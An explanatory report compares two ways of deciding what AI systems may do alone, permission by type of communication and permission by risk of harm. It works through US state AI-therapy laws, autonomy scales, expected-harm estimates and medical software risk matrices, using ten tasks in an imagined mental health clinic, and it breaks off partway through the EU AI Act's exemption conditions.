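# Granting AI autonomy by type of communication or by task risk

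## Two ways to decide what an AI system may do alone

A permission rule for artificial intelligence is a written instruction that specifies which tasks an AI system may carry out and when a person must decide, approve or watch. The system's autonomy is how far it acts without a person doing any of these. Such rules became a practical matter once software built on language models could do more than answer questions. A program that drafts a letter can now also book an appointment, file a claim and send a message, so a clinic, law office or service desk that installs it must decide which of these tasks it may do alone.

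Legislatures, licensing boards, hospitals, law firms and large companies all write these rules. The Illinois General Assembly passed the *Wellness and Oversight for Psychological Resources Act* in 2025, Nevada adopted a similar measure that year, and five more states followed in 2026, according to Becker's Behavioral Health's *5 states restrict AI therapy chatbots in 2026* (2026). Licensing boards put their rules in professional conduct codes. Mount Sinai Health System's *MSHS AI Implementation and Use Policy* (2025) requires approval for each use of a product, so a tool approved for billing needs new approval before anyone tries it on intake. The American Medical Association's *How to develop AI policies that work for your organization's needs* recommends that every health organisation's policy list permitted and prohibited uses. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues,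 2026) sets out a scheme for ExxonMobil's own systems.

### Category rules and consequence rules

A category rule permits or forbids AI according to the type of communication or work involved. For example, a clinic might let AI schedule, bill and keep records but forbid it to counsel patients. Anyone applying the rule needs to know only what type of work a task is.

Ohio has a rule of this form for counselors, social workers and family therapists. The Ohio Administrative Code's *Standards of ethical practice and professional conduct* (2025) requires the licensed professional to develop and approve all notes, assessments, diagnoses, treatment plans and client correspondence, none of which may be the "sole work product" of software. Read literally, the rule applies however minor the document is, so it treats a two-line letter about a change of office address the same as a diagnosis.

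A consequence rule permits or forbids AI based on how severe and how likely the harm from an error is. The clinic's rule might let AI act alone where a phone call would fix the worst likely mistake, and require a clinician to decide wherever a mistake could injure someone. To apply such a rule, an organisation has to estimate the likelihood of harm and its severity, meaning how bad the result is if the AI errs and nobody catches it. Organisations often plot the two on a grid called a risk matrix.

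The Kansas Health Institute's *AI Use Policy Template for Hospitals* (2026), which hospitals can fill in and adopt, comes close to this form. It makes human oversight "proportional to risk" and sorts uses into three tiers. Tier A covers anything that could directly affect patient safety or legally protected rights, and a licensed clinician reviews every output. Tier B covers operations such as staff scheduling, with a lighter quality check. Tier C covers low-risk internal work, such as correcting the grammar of a document that contains nothing sensitive. If a use expands to include clinical decisions, patient data or more automation, the hospital must move it to the higher tier before continuing.

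Few real rules use only one of these approaches, though. The template's Tier A also includes any processing of protected health information, a criterion based on the type of data rather than the effect of an error. An insurance claim names a patient and a condition, so it belongs in Tier A by that criterion, even though the template lists billing software as an example of Tier B.

### What a system can do, what it may do, and who is watching

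Capability, permission and supervision are separate matters, but arguments about "autonomy", and even definitions of it, tend to confuse them. *Defining AI Agents* (Lassiter and Bent, 2026), a survey of the field, defines autonomy as the capacity to operate without external guidance. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) treats it as a design decision about the extent to which an agent acts without its user's involvement. An agent here is an AI system that takes actions through software tools. A better model is automatically more autonomous under the first definition, but under the second, even a very capable model can have almost no autonomy because somebody decided that it should ask before every step.

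Zheng and colleagues make the same point with a comparison to ordinary workplaces, where an employee may be perfectly able to do a job alone and still need a signature first. They grade each system twice. The capability grade runs from C1, a model that recognises patterns when someone calls on it, to C5, a system that could run a whole operation. The permission grade runs from A1 to A5:

- At A1 ("hands on") a person calls the system for one bounded task at a time.
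- At A2 ("instructions on") the system advises, and people carry out every action.
- At A3 ("eyes on") the system acts under supervision. A person approves each action, or the action is reversible, or the organisation has some means of limiting the damage.
- At A4 ("mind on") people set the goal and the limits but do not approve individual steps.
- At A5 ("mind off") people set policy and the system runs within it.

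A system's capability level limits its permission level, so a C3 system can have A3 at most. Reviewers then lower the permission level if the risk is unacceptable. If the risk is too high even at A1, the system goes back for redesign.

ExxonMobil gives two systems less autonomy than their capabilities would allow. One finds and repairs gaps in drilling data. It can plan and complete the whole job (C4), but the company holds it at A3 because unsupervised repairs can corrupt data that other systems use. The other helps engineers review about 20,000 oil field reports a year. It could act under supervision (C3), but it only advises (A2), because nobody can check its conclusions against an independent record and a sizing mistake can't be corrected once the equipment is down the well. The company could also run the first system at A2 and later move it up to A3 without reassessing its capability.

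Usage data suggest a similar gap elsewhere. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) tracked how long the coding agent Claude Code works before it stops or a user interrupts it. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest stretches grew from under 25 minutes to over 45. The increase was smooth across model releases, and Anthropic concluded that models could handle more autonomy than people were giving them. This inference rests on one company's product, used overwhelmingly by programmers, and Anthropic lists other possible causes, such as users taking on more ambitious projects. Even so, some mismatch between what models can do and what people let them do is likely in any setting.

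Researchers have studied supervision for longer. *TrustX Agent Risk Classification Framework (ARC)* (2026) traces graded scales of automation back to Sheridan and Verplank, who devised a ten-level scale for remote-controlled undersea vehicles. Feng and colleagues use five levels and name each after the role left to the user. The right-hand column below applies these five levels to the task of compiling a list of outside services for a clinic patient.

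| User's role | What the person does | Compiling a referral list |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Plans and directs the work; the agent helps on request | The therapist looks for services and asks the agent which ones take the patient's insurance |
| Collaborator | Shares the planning and the work, and can take over at any time | The therapist and the agent both add to a shared list, and the therapist edits the agent's entries |
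| Consultant | Gives preferences and feedback while the agent leads | The agent asks how far the patient can travel, then builds the list |
| Approver | Steps in only when the agent is stuck or about to do something consequential | The agent builds the list and waits for a yes before sending it |
| Observer | Reads the activity log and can switch the agent off | The agent builds the list and sends it |

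Feng and colleagues think the operator role suits high-stakes work that needs expertise, and the approver role suits work with many small decisions. A weakness they see in the approver role is that people who approve all day stop reading what they approve.

A clinic's rule based on these roles has to specify the role of the clinician or staff member, because Feng and colleagues define the user as whoever issues the initial request. When a patient at home asks the clinic's chatbot for help, the patient is the user and may well be an active collaborator. Under the framework, the chatbot's autonomy would then be modest, but from the clinic's side it is close to the maximum because no staff member is involved.

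*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) applied the five levels to 30 widely used agents and found that a single product could span several of them. In an ordinary chat the user is an operator, but in the same product's "deep research" mode the user is anywhere from a consultant to an observer. On business platforms, staff design the workflow by hand, but once it is live, a new email can trigger it and it may run to the end with nobody involved.

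Supervision can also change while the AI's permitted task stays the same. Utah has an agreement with a company called Legion, whose AI may renew existing prescriptions for certain psychiatric medicines, such as common antidepressants. According to the Utah Department of Commerce, a physician reviews each of the first 250 requests before the prescription goes to the pharmacy, and the AI must reach more than 98 percent agreement with the physician. For the next 1,000 requests, the review comes afterwards and the required agreement rises to 99 percent. After that, reviewers check a random sample each month.

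People can also supervise an AI system without approving each action. Anthropic found that new users of Claude Code let it run without approving individual actions in about 20 percent of sessions, while users with 750 sessions of experience did so in more than 40 percent. But the experienced users interrupted it more often, in about 9 percent of turns compared with 5 percent for beginners. They seem to have replaced advance approval with monitoring. That works for code because a programmer can usually undo the changes.

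Safin and Balta (2026) point out in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI* that whether an action can be undone depends on the action, not on who approved it. A caseworker can amend a pending note, but taking back a submitted filing requires a formal cancellation or an appeal. Safin and Balta therefore grade a system's reach, meaning what it can see and change, separately from how much a person is involved. In their view, an agent that can only read outside sources may run nearly unattended because it cannot alter any official record. A clinic can enforce limits by withholding access, since an AI system with no access to the outgoing mail cannot send anything, however well it writes letters.

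### Ten tasks in an imagined clinic

The comparison of the two rules needs a fixed set of cases. Picture an outpatient mental health clinic with a few therapists, one prescriber and a front desk. Its AI system has access to the calendar, the billing software, the patient records and the message inbox, and the clinic is deciding whether to let it do the following:

1. Send a patient a reminder of tomorrow's appointment.
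2. File an insurance claim for a session.
3. Move the appointment of a patient who writes that things have got worse.
4. Transcribe a therapy session and draft the therapist's note.
5. Summarise six past notes for the prescriber before a medication review.
6. Score a depression questionnaire that a patient has filled in.
7. Compile a referral list of outside services.
8. Draft a reply to a patient who asks about side effects.
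9. Lead a patient through a breathing exercise between sessions.
10. Answer a night-time message that mentions self-harm.

Assuming the system is technically able to do all ten, the clinic only has to decide what to permit and how to supervise it. Some of the wording already implies a supervisor, since someone has to sign or send a draft. A reply at two in the morning would go out without review unless the clinic pays someone to be on call.

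### Why each kind of rule appeals

A task's category is quick to identify. The receptionist can tell that a reminder is scheduling without knowing how often the software gets a date wrong, and an inspector can check compliance later from a list of what the system did. Category rules also fit existing law. The state therapy laws rest largely on the power to license professionals, and licensing has always worked by dividing work by kind. Category rules also go out of date fairly slowly. Zheng and colleagues warn that rules tied to the abilities of particular models become outdated as the models improve, but an upgrade does little to change what "counselling" means.

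People care about how severe the harm from an AI's answer could be, rather than whether the answer belonged to a permitted category. Utah's agreement with Legion uses severity to set limits within a single category. The AI handles only prescription renewals, but it may not renew antipsychotics, benzodiazepines or controlled substances, and it must send patients with signs of suicidality, mania or pregnancy straight to a human clinician.

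Some evidence suggests that developers already sort tasks this way without a written rule. Anthropic had its Claude model score almost a million agent actions from 1 to 10, once for risk and once for autonomy. Sending meeting reminders averaged 1.7 for risk and 7.6 for autonomy, while retrieving patients' medical records averaged 4.4 and 3.2. Few groups of actions scored high on both. People may be limiting autonomy where the stakes are high, but high-stakes actions were also rare in the sample, and that alone could explain the pattern.

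A consequence rule is harder to apply because the severity of the consequences isn't obvious from the task, so someone has to estimate it. At Mount Sinai, a review board does this for any tool used in patient care. The KHI template has a blank where the hospital names who is responsible, with the compliance or IT department as suggestions.

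## Writing the categories: office work, records and direct contact

A category rule spares people from estimating harm only if they can tell which category a task belongs to, so most of the drafting effort goes into definitions. The US therapy laws are useful examples because several states began with almost the same wording and then changed it.

### The Illinois Act

The Act that the Illinois General Assembly passed has been in force since August 2025. It sorts the work around therapy into three categories:

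- Administrative support means tasks that assist a licensed professional and "do not involve communication". The Act's examples are managing appointments and reminders, processing bills and insurance claims, and drafting general messages about logistics that contain no therapeutic advice.
- Supplementary support means tasks that assist the professional, involve no therapeutic communication and are not administrative support. The examples are keeping client records, including therapy notes; analysing anonymised data to track progress or find trends, subject to a professional's review; and organising outside resources or referrals.
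- Therapeutic communication means any interaction in a clinical or professional setting, spoken, written or non-verbal, whose purpose is to diagnose, treat or address a person's mental, emotional or behavioural health concerns. This reaches well beyond the counselling session. One of the examples is "offering emotional support, reassurance, or empathy" to someone in distress.

A therapist may use AI for both kinds of support while keeping full responsibility for its interactions, its outputs and its use of data. The therapist may not let AI do any of four things:

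1. make independent therapeutic decisions;
2. engage in therapeutic communication with a client directly;
3. produce treatment plans or recommendations for therapy that the therapist has not reviewed and approved;
4. detect emotions or mental states.

Human review makes only some of these lawful. A treatment plan drafted by AI becomes lawful once the therapist approves it, and a decision is no longer "independent" if the therapist makes it. But AI may not counsel a client or detect a client's mood, even with human review.

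A separate clause bars any person or company from offering therapy to the public in Illinois, through AI or otherwise, unless a licensed professional conducts it.

Before AI records or transcribes a session, the therapist must tell clients in writing that AI will be used and for what purpose, and clients must consent in writing. Accepting general terms of use does not count as consent. The duty covers only recorded or transcribed sessions, so a therapist who types a note and has AI tidy it up needs no consent under this Act. Some readers interpret the duty too broadly. Helms (2025), in *Consideration of Artificial Intelligence (AI) Regulation and Disclosure Requirements for Licensees*, a memo for California's Board of Behavioral Sciences, applies it to supplementary support in general. The blogger levon003, in *An Illinois AI therapy ban*, expects that therapists may have to disclose even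 the search feature in their email.

The Act exempts religious counselling, peer support, and publicly available self-help or educational material that does not claim to offer therapy. The line between self-help and therapy is unclear, and levon003 suspects that some therapy products could be repositioned as self-help tools.

Illinois's professional regulator can impose a fine of up to $10,000 per violation, based on "the degree of harm and the circumstances". The severity of harm therefore affects the fine but not what the state allows AI to do.

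### A fault in the first definition

The Act defines administrative support as work that does not involve communication, but two of its examples, appointment reminders and general messages about logistics, are communications.

The likely fix is to let the specific examples prevail over the general words, which keeps the reminder in administrative support. This helps less with tasks that are not on the list. Suppose an AI voice system answers the clinic's phone and gives a caller directions to the building. This is not scheduling, billing or drafting, and the general words exclude it from administrative support. The Act would then class it as supplementary support, along with therapy notes, because that category covers any task that assists the therapist, involves no therapeutic communication and is not administrative.

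This fault does little damage in Illinois, because the Act permits both kinds of support on the same terms, apart from the consent rule for recorded sessions. It would matter much more in a clinic that copied the definitions but set different permissions for each. If AI could do administrative work alone but needed a clinician's sign-off for supplementary work, a clinician would have to approve the directions.

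Adding the word "therapeutic" solves the problem. The Maine Legislature's *An Act to Regulate the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) already excluded only "therapeutic communication" from administrative support when it first appeared in January 2026. Colorado's law does the same.

### What Colorado changed

Colorado's House Bill 26-1195 keeps the three Illinois categories but changes much of their content. The governor signed it on June 3, 2026, and it took effect on August 12, according to the Colorado General Assembly's official summary, *Psychotherapy Artificial Intelligence Restrictions* (2026). The details below come from the full text, *Concerning Restrictions on the Use of Artificial Intelligence Relating to Psychotherapy Services*.

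Colorado's category of supplementary support is broader and includes collecting information through mood rating scales, intake questionnaires, symptom and sleep tracking, and similar structured tools. Colorado also dropped the word "anonymized" from the example about analysing data, which makes sense because it is hard to track a client's progress without knowing which data are theirs.

Colorado, unlike Illinois, does not ban detecting emotions or mental states. levon003 points out that the Illinois ban prohibits tools that infer a patient's mental state from a session transcript, and that it might also cover moderation filters in online communities run by mental health professionals. By the same reasoning, it might cover a filter that scans a clinic's inbox for signs of suicidal thinking and pages the therapist on call. The Illinois Act has no exception for safety alerts, so a clinic there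 would need legal advice before installing such a filter.

Colorado's law also lacks Illinois's ban on AI making independent therapeutic decisions, but the practical difference is small. Colorado professionals may not use AI to provide, direct or guide psychotherapy, diagnosis or treatment planning unless they meet the law's conditions on live participation and review.

Colorado's main departure is that AI may take part in therapeutic communication if the professional, the client and the AI system all interact in real time. A professional who only reads the transcript afterwards does not meet this condition, and one who sits silently in the room probably doesn't either, because the law requires "active participation". A therapist could therefore have AI play a difficult relative in a role-play exercise during a session. In Illinois the same exercise looks unlawful even with the therapist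 present, because the AI would be interacting directly with the client.

Colorado's law, as written, is stricter than Illinois's about review. It makes professionals responsible for reviewing "any outputs" of AI used for support work, including administrative work. Read literally, that covers every appointment reminder the AI produces. The law does not specify when the review must happen, so a clinic might argue that reading the full log once a week is enough, but reading only a sample would be harder to defend.

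Consent to recording works much as it does in Illinois, but a therapist also cannot turn clients away for refusing, and one consent lasts until the purpose or manner of use materially changes. A Florida bill that Helms attached to the memo would instead have required consent at least 24 hours before the session.

The Colorado law exempts professionals who use or recommend wellness tools, including those for guided meditation, journaling, mood monitoring, breathing exercises and therapeutic homework. To qualify, a tool must not diagnose or treat mental health disorders, and it must state conspicuously that it is no substitute for clinical care.

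That list surprisingly includes "therapeutic session summaries" and safety planning, which normally means working out what a person at risk of suicide will do in a crisis. Because the exemption is from the whole section, the maker of a note-taking product could argue that a suitable disclaimer also frees its users from the consent rule. Legislators seem unlikely to have meant this, and a clinic would be unwise to rely on that argument.

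A second exemption covers products that the federal Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has authorised to deliver behavioural health interventions. It is oddly narrow, because it also applies only if the product does not diagnose or treat a disorder, and companies often seek authorisation because their products do treat one.

The two states also have different rules for companies that sell chatbots directly to the public. Illinois forbids them to provide therapy, while Colorado forbids them to present an AI system as providing psychotherapy, as equivalent to a licensed professional, or as offering the confidentiality of a therapist's office. A company whose chatbot counsels people but isn't presented as a therapist faces more legal risk in Illinois.

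### Nevada, Vermont and Maine

Nevada acted before Illinois. Its law permits a single category of AI work, administrative support, which includes records, scheduling and billing (Nevada Legislature, 2025). Professionals may not use AI "in connection with" providing care "directly to a patient". The law requires them to check the accuracy of what AI produces only for billing and session notes, not for scheduling.

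Vermont's final law has no support categories. Early versions of the Vermont General Assembly's *An act relating to regulating the use of artificial intelligence* (2026) had both categories, and the first also banned emotion detection. The final version lets a mental health professional use AI tools that comply with federal health privacy law, provided the professional reviews and approves any mental health services. This rule is much simpler to draft, but it depends almost entirely on the word "approves", which the law does not define. The legislature has asked an advisory council for recommendations by January 2027, so this may change.

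Maine followed Illinois most closely. The Maine Legislature enacted its amended bill in April 2026. According to Orrick's *Maine*, a page in the law firm's tracker of AI laws, the bill keeps both support categories and three of the four Illinois bans. Of the five states discussed here, only Illinois has the fourth ban, on detecting emotions.

| | Nevada AB 406 | Vermont H.816 | Maine LD 2082 |
|---|---|---|---|
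| In force | July 2025 | 2026, on passage | July 2026 |
| Support categories | One: administrative, including records | None | Two: administrative and supplementary |
| What professionals may not do with AI | Provide care directly to a patient | Deliver mental health services without reviewing and approving them | Let AI decide independently, communicate therapeutically, or issue unreviewed recommendations or plans |
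| Consent to recording | No clause | No clause | Written notice, including how the AI collects and processes data, and consent |
| Notable exceptions | Self-help products that do not purport to offer professional care | Approved research; FDA-authorised products that a professional prescribes or recommends | Approved research; certain federally authorised uses |
| Sanctions | Up to $15,000 per violation for AI companies; discipline for professionals | Consumer protection law; discipline for professionals | Unfair trade practices law; discipline for professionals |

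Counts of states with such laws vary because people count different things. Ruder (2026), in *The 7 states that ban AI therapy chatbots*, lists these five plus Rhode Island and Tennessee. In April 2026, MultiState's *How States Are Regulating AI Mental Health Chatbots* also counted Utah, which allows such chatbots with proper disclosure, and Idaho, which forbids them to present themselves as qualified professionals. MultiState describes Tennessee's law in the same terms as Idaho's, so it is unclear why Ruder includes Tennessee but not Idaho.

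*What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) gives a larger figure, twelve, but it counts a different kind of law, which covers chatbots that hold ongoing conversations with users. These laws place duties on the bots' providers, such as disclosing that the user is talking to AI, protecting minors and having a protocol for crises. Nine of the twelve take effect only in 2027. Colorado and Rhode Island have both kinds of law, so a clinic there that offers its own chatbot should check both.

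### California: a disclaimer instead of a ban

California's AB 3030, in force since January 2025 as section 1339.75 of the Health and Safety Code, also separates administrative from clinical messages, but forbids neither. It applies to health facilities, clinics and doctors' practices that use generative AI to write or speak to patients about "patient clinical information", meaning information about a patient's health status. The definition excludes appointment scheduling, billing and other clerical matters.

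A clinical message produced by generative AI must include a disclaimer saying so, along with clear instructions for reaching a human. The disclaimer goes at the beginning of a letter or email, stays visible throughout an online chat or video, and plays at the start and end of an audio message.

None of this applies if a licensed or certified human health care provider has read and reviewed the message. An AI-written reply about side effects can therefore go out without a disclaimer if the clinic's prescriber has checked it, but not if only the receptionist has.

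Under this rule, a clinic that cannot tell whether a message is clinical can add the disclaimer anyway and lose very little, whereas a clinic in Illinois that gets the category wrong may have broken the law. Vague categories cause fewer problems when the duty attached to them is light. The drawback is that a disclaimer does not make dangerous advice safe. In August 2026 California's legislators were considering SB 903, a bill that would ban advertising chatbots as therapy and add rules for AI in formal health settings, as Ibarra (2026) reported in *As AI ‘therapists’ dish out advice, California lawmakers try to set some limits*.

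### Choices for the drafter

A drafter first has to choose what the categories depend on. The statutes use purpose, content, channel and audience, often several at once. A breathing exercise written by AI is one example of what a drafter might have to categorize.

If purpose is the test, the exercise is therapeutic when a clinic gives it to a patient to treat panic attacks, and ordinary wellness advice when the aim is general relaxation. Colorado draws nearly this line by not counting guidance that promotes overall well-being as therapeutic communication. Purpose is close to what legislators care about, but an inspector cannot observe it, and a clinic can state any purpose it likes in its policy.

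A content test classifies a message by its words. The exercise gets the same classification in both cases, and anyone can check it by reading the text. AB 3030 uses a content test based on whether a message concerns the patient's health status. The weakness is that harmless messages qualify too, such as a note that a blood test came back normal.

A channel test classifies the exercise by how it reaches the patient, whether by text, on the phone or in a live session. This is the easiest test to check from a log. The American Association of State Counseling Boards, in guidance that Helms includes, partly groups technology this way, placing secure messaging under "communication and collaboration tools". But the same messaging tool could carry very different messages, from directions to the building to a conversation about suicide. The Illinois phrase "do not involve communication" is the most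 extreme case of this problem.

An audience test classifies AI output by who receives it. Under this test, if an exercise goes to the therapist, who decides whether to pass it on, the AI has not dealt with a patient. Nevada's phrase "directly to a patient" creates this kind of test.

For a clinic's own policy, audience is probably the best first test, with content as the second for anything that reaches patients. The clinic can then use purpose to decide the few remaining cases.

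The drafter must also decide whether the lists of examples are open or closed. The support lists in Illinois, Colorado and Nevada are all open, so a task they don't name can still qualify if it fits the definition. Supplementary support in Illinois and Colorado covers everything left over, so a new task that assists the therapist is permitted unless it involves therapeutic communication or is specifically banned. Open lists suit a legislature, which cannot amend the law every time a vendor adds a feature. A clinic can amend its policy quickly, so it can use a closed list of permitted tasks and require staff to ask before using AI for anything else.

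A bill introduced in the Mississippi Legislature instead listed what support services include and then what they do not, using the four Illinois bans for the second list. This is practical because a therapist looking up what AI may do will find the limits in the same place.

Finally, many tasks are mixed. A message can confirm a new appointment and also suggest cutting down on coffee until then. None of these statutes has a general clause on mixed tasks. Under the Illinois wording, a message about logistics is administrative only if it does not include therapeutic advice, which implies that one sentence of advice takes the whole message out of the category.

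That is sensible for a message, which has to be sent whole. Larger tasks are often better split, so that AI finds the new slot and a person writes the reply. A policy should state which approach applies and who decides when staff disagree, or the software's default settings will determine which approach is used.

### The ten tasks, sorted

The table applies the Illinois and Colorado laws to the ten tasks in the imagined clinic. "By name" means the statute lists the task or something very close to it.

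| Task | Illinois | Colorado |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Appointment reminder | Administrative, by name | Administrative, by name |
| 2. Insurance claim | Administrative, by name | Administrative, by name |
| 3. Moving the appointment of a patient who feels worse | Administrative if AI only changes the time; judging the patient's condition may break the detection ban | Administrative if AI only changes the time |
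| 4. Transcribing a session and drafting the note | Supplementary, with written consent | Supplementary, with written consent |
| 5. Summarising six notes for the prescriber | Supplementary | Supplementary |
| 6. Scoring a depression questionnaire | Unclear: supplementary support or detecting a mental state | Supplementary, with professional review |
| 7. Referral list | Supplementary, by name | Supplementary, by name |
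| 8. Draft reply about side effects | Unclear, even if a clinician reviews it | Probably permitted if a professional reviews and approves it |
| 9. Breathing exercise between sessions | Therapeutic communication, so forbidden | Exempt if the tool carries the disclaimer and does not treat a disorder |
| 10. Reply to a night-time message about self-harm | Therapeutic communication, so forbidden | Forbidden unless a professional takes part live; a crisis directory is exempt |

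The routine office tasks and the referral list are easy to categorize. The patient who feels worse (task 3) is harder because a person would naturally reply, "I'm sorry to hear that". This is arguably empathy in response to distress, which both states count as therapeutic communication. An AI system that follows the law would have to confirm Thursday at ten and say nothing more.

For the questionnaire (task 6), Colorado lists mood rating scales and intake questionnaires under collecting information, and scoring them fits the neighbouring example of analysing data to track progress. In Illinois, a depression score is hard to describe as anything but an estimate of a mental state. But adding up ticked boxes is arithmetic, so a tool that does only that may not count as AI under the Illinois definition, which requires a system that "infers" something from its input. levon003 reads that definition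 as including even simple if-then programs. An Illinois clinic could avoid the question by having a person add up the score, which takes about a minute.

Two parts of the Illinois Act are in tension over the reply about side effects (task 8). The third ban implies that AI may generate therapeutic recommendations if a professional approves them. But the Act allows AI only for administrative and supplementary support, neither of which may involve therapeutic communication, and a letter advising a patient about psychiatric medicine may well be therapeutic communication. The text leaves open whether drafting such a letter "involves" therapeutic communication when a clinician sends it. The rules also depend on the prescriber's qualification, because the Act's definition of a licensed professional includes advanced practice psychiatric nurses but excludes physicians. The four bans therefore apply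 to the nurse but not the psychiatrist, whereas Nevada's law covers both.

The two states' laws differ most on the breathing exercise (task 9). In Illinois, a clinic that uses AI to lead one of its patients through an exercise for anxiety is providing a therapeutic strategy, and the self-help exemption covers only material available to the public. Colorado exempts breathing exercises by name, but the clinic would still have to avoid presenting the exercise as treatment for the patient's anxiety disorder, which may be difficult if that is why the therapist assigned it.

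Neither state lets AI hold a supportive conversation by itself with the patient who writes at night about self-harm (task 10). An automatic reply containing only a crisis line number is probably lawful in both. Colorado exempts crisis resource directories, and in Illinois the clinic could argue that the number is an external resource for client use. However, if the AI system sends the number only to patients whose messages suggest a crisis, it has to recognise the crisis first, so the Illinois ban on detecting mental states applies. An Illinois clinic can avoid this by sending the number in reply to every after-hours message.

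## Grading tasks by the harm an error can do

A consequence rule does not need definitions like these, but it does need a grade for every task. The simplest way to produce one is to multiply four quantities:

*expected harm = uses × error rate × share of errors not caught × harm per error*

The last quantity is severity, which the clinic can measure in any convenient unit. One unit might be the nuisance of a wasted visit.

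The following figures for two of the clinic's tasks are invented. The AI sends 1,000 appointment reminders a month and gets 2 percent of them wrong. Patients or receptionists notice half of the mistakes in time, and each of the rest counts as one unit of harm. The expected harm is 1,000 × 0.02 × 0.5 × 1 = 10 units. The AI also writes 100 note summaries a month for the prescriber. Three percent contain an error, the prescriber misses 70 percent of those, and each missed error counts as 50 units of harm because it may lead to the wrong prescription. The expected harm is 100 × 0.03 × 0.7 × 50 = 105 units.

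The summaries therefore do about ten times as much total harm as the reminders, although there are a tenth as many, so their harm per use is about a hundred times greater. The totals are the better guide to where staff should spend their checking time, since reading every reminder before it goes out could prevent at most 10 units of harm a month. A patient deciding whether to accept an AI summary would care more about the harm per use.

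All of this depends on guesses, and the result can change a lot when they do:

| Change to the guesses | Reminders | Summaries |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 105 |
| The prescriber misses 10 percent of summary errors instead of 70 | 10 | 15 |
| A missed summary error costs 5 units instead of 50 | 10 | 10.5 |
| One in 100 missed reminder errors costs 1,000 units, because a patient in crisis misses an appointment | 110 | 105 |
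| Three favourable guesses about summaries (1 percent wrong, 10 percent missed, 20 units each) | 10 | 2 |
| Three unfavourable guesses (6 percent wrong, 90 percent missed, 100 units each) | 10 | 540 |

None of the guesses in the last two rows is absurd, yet one result is 270 times the other. It is therefore more useful to work out how wrong a guess would have to be to change the decision. With the other figures fixed, summaries remain the more harmful task as long as a missed error does more than about 5 units of harm. A prescriber can probably judge with some confidence whether it does, even if nobody can say whether the harm is 30 or 80 units.

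The row about the patient in crisis shows that a rare disaster can dominate the total, yet people leave out such outcomes when they think about reminders. The formula can also count a thousand small nuisances as equal to one grave injury. A clinic that rejects that equivalence needs a separate limit on the worst outcome it will allow, whatever the average.

Some properties of a task are easier to judge than its error rate. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026) lists eleven that matter when handing work to an AI agent, and three of them bear directly on the formula. Criticality is roughly the harm per error. Verifiability, or how easily someone can check the result, affects the share of errors not caught. Reversibility affects how much harm remains after someone notices an error. The paper classes drafting an email as reversible and sending one to an outsider as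 irreversible, so the clinic's reply about side effects would get a higher grade if the AI could also send it.

### When nobody knows the error rate

The error rate is usually the least certain of the four numbers. *Characterization Considerations for Medical Device Software and Software-Specific Risk* (2025), a guidance document from the International Medical Device Regulators Forum (IMDRF), finds no broad consensus on how to estimate the probability that software will fail. It suggests setting that probability to 1 and estimating the rest from other factors. In the invented example, this gives 500 units for reminders and 3,500 for summaries. These figures are not forecasts, because they compare the tasks on the assumption that the software always fails. That assumption removes one guess, but it also gives a reliable product the same grade as an unreliable one.

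The same guidance recommends grading software before considering any safeguards. Otherwise a clinic could call the summaries low-risk because the prescriber reads them, and then stop asking the prescriber to read them carefully because they are rated low-risk.

A clinic can also test the software, but small tests prove less than people expect. In *CRAB-H*, a proposed scheme for certifying care robots, Eide and Holt (2026) note that a robot with no failures in 20 trials could still have a true failure rate of up to about 14 percent, at the usual 95 percent confidence level. By the same arithmetic, 100 flawless summaries would only just rule out an error rate of 3 percent, and ruling out 1 percent takes about 300. The imagined clinic would need to check every summary against the original notes for three months, and it might have to start again after a model update.

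### The medical software matrix

Without those numbers, tasks can still be graded by facts known in advance. IMDRF (2014) does this for software that serves a medical purpose without being part of a physical device. Its two criteria are how serious the patient's condition is and how directly the software's output leads to action.

| Patient's condition | Software only informs | Software drives management | Software treats or diagnoses |
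|---|---|---|---|
| Non-serious | I | I | II |
| Serious | I | II | III |
| Critical | II | III | IV |

Category IV has the highest impact and category I the lowest. A condition is critical if accurate or timely action is vital to avoid death, long-term disability or another serious deterioration. It is serious if accurate treatment is important to avoid unnecessary interventions or lasting harm, but someone normally has time to notice a bad recommendation. Non-serious conditions progress slowly and predictably and need only minor treatment.

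The columns describe how close the software is to the decision. Software that "treats or diagnoses" provides information for immediate or near-term action, or delivers the therapy. Software that "drives" management guides the next test or treatment, for example by sorting patients by urgency. Software that "informs" gathers options or background and triggers no immediate action. Software that analyses brain scans to choose a treatment for acute stroke is in category IV. An app that listens for interrupted breathing during sleep and sounds a tone to wake the sleeper is in category III.

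If a product has uses in several rows, the highest category applies. The maker must reconsider the category whenever a software change alters the product's stated purpose.

The matrix does not include error rates. It also omits the software's transparency, which IMDRF leaves the maker to manage after the category is settled. Leaving these out makes the matrix quick to use, and two people with the same description of a product should usually reach the same cell.

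The framework can still be hard to apply. Reminders and insurance claims are outside the matrix because they have no medical purpose. A summary of past notes would count as informing, which includes aggregating relevant information, so it belongs in category I for most of the clinic's patients and category II for those in a critical state. But the depression questionnaire could go in either of two columns. The framework lists screening for a disease under "treats or diagnoses" and identifying early signs of one under "drives", and the questionnaire arguably does both. For a patient with a serious condition, the first column would put it in category III and the second in category II.

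The framework also treats a serious condition as critical when a lay person uses the software without a specialist's support. If a clinic gave patients an AI breathing exercise as treatment for an anxiety disorder, and no therapist followed their progress, the exercise could fall into category IV with the stroke software. That seems too high for a breathing exercise, but the reason for the rule is sensible, since a patient alone at home is less likely to notice the software's mistakes.

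### Lists of high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act of 2024 regulates AI in general, so it cannot rely on a medical matrix and mostly uses lists instead. The Act treats two groups of AI systems as high-risk. The first is systems that are regulated products, or safety components of them, where the product needs an outside assessment before sale, as many medical devices do. The second is systems with uses listed in Annex III, which covers areas such as education, employment, credit, public benefits, law enforcement and justice. The list includes systems that triage emergency patients. High-risk systems must meet requirements such as risk management, record-keeping, human oversight and accuracy.

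People can use the list without estimating expected harm, because legislators have already judged which uses are dangerous. The list is coarse, though. Software that sorts job applications into folders and software that rejects applicants are both used in recruitment, but they can do very different harm.

Article 6(3) deals with this by exempting a system on the Annex III list if it poses no significant risk to health, safety or fundamental rights, including by not materially influencing the outcome of a decision. At least one of four conditions must hold:

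1. The system performs a narrow procedural task, such as sorting incoming documents into classes or spotting duplicates.
2. It improves the result of something a person has already done, such as the wording of a finished letter.
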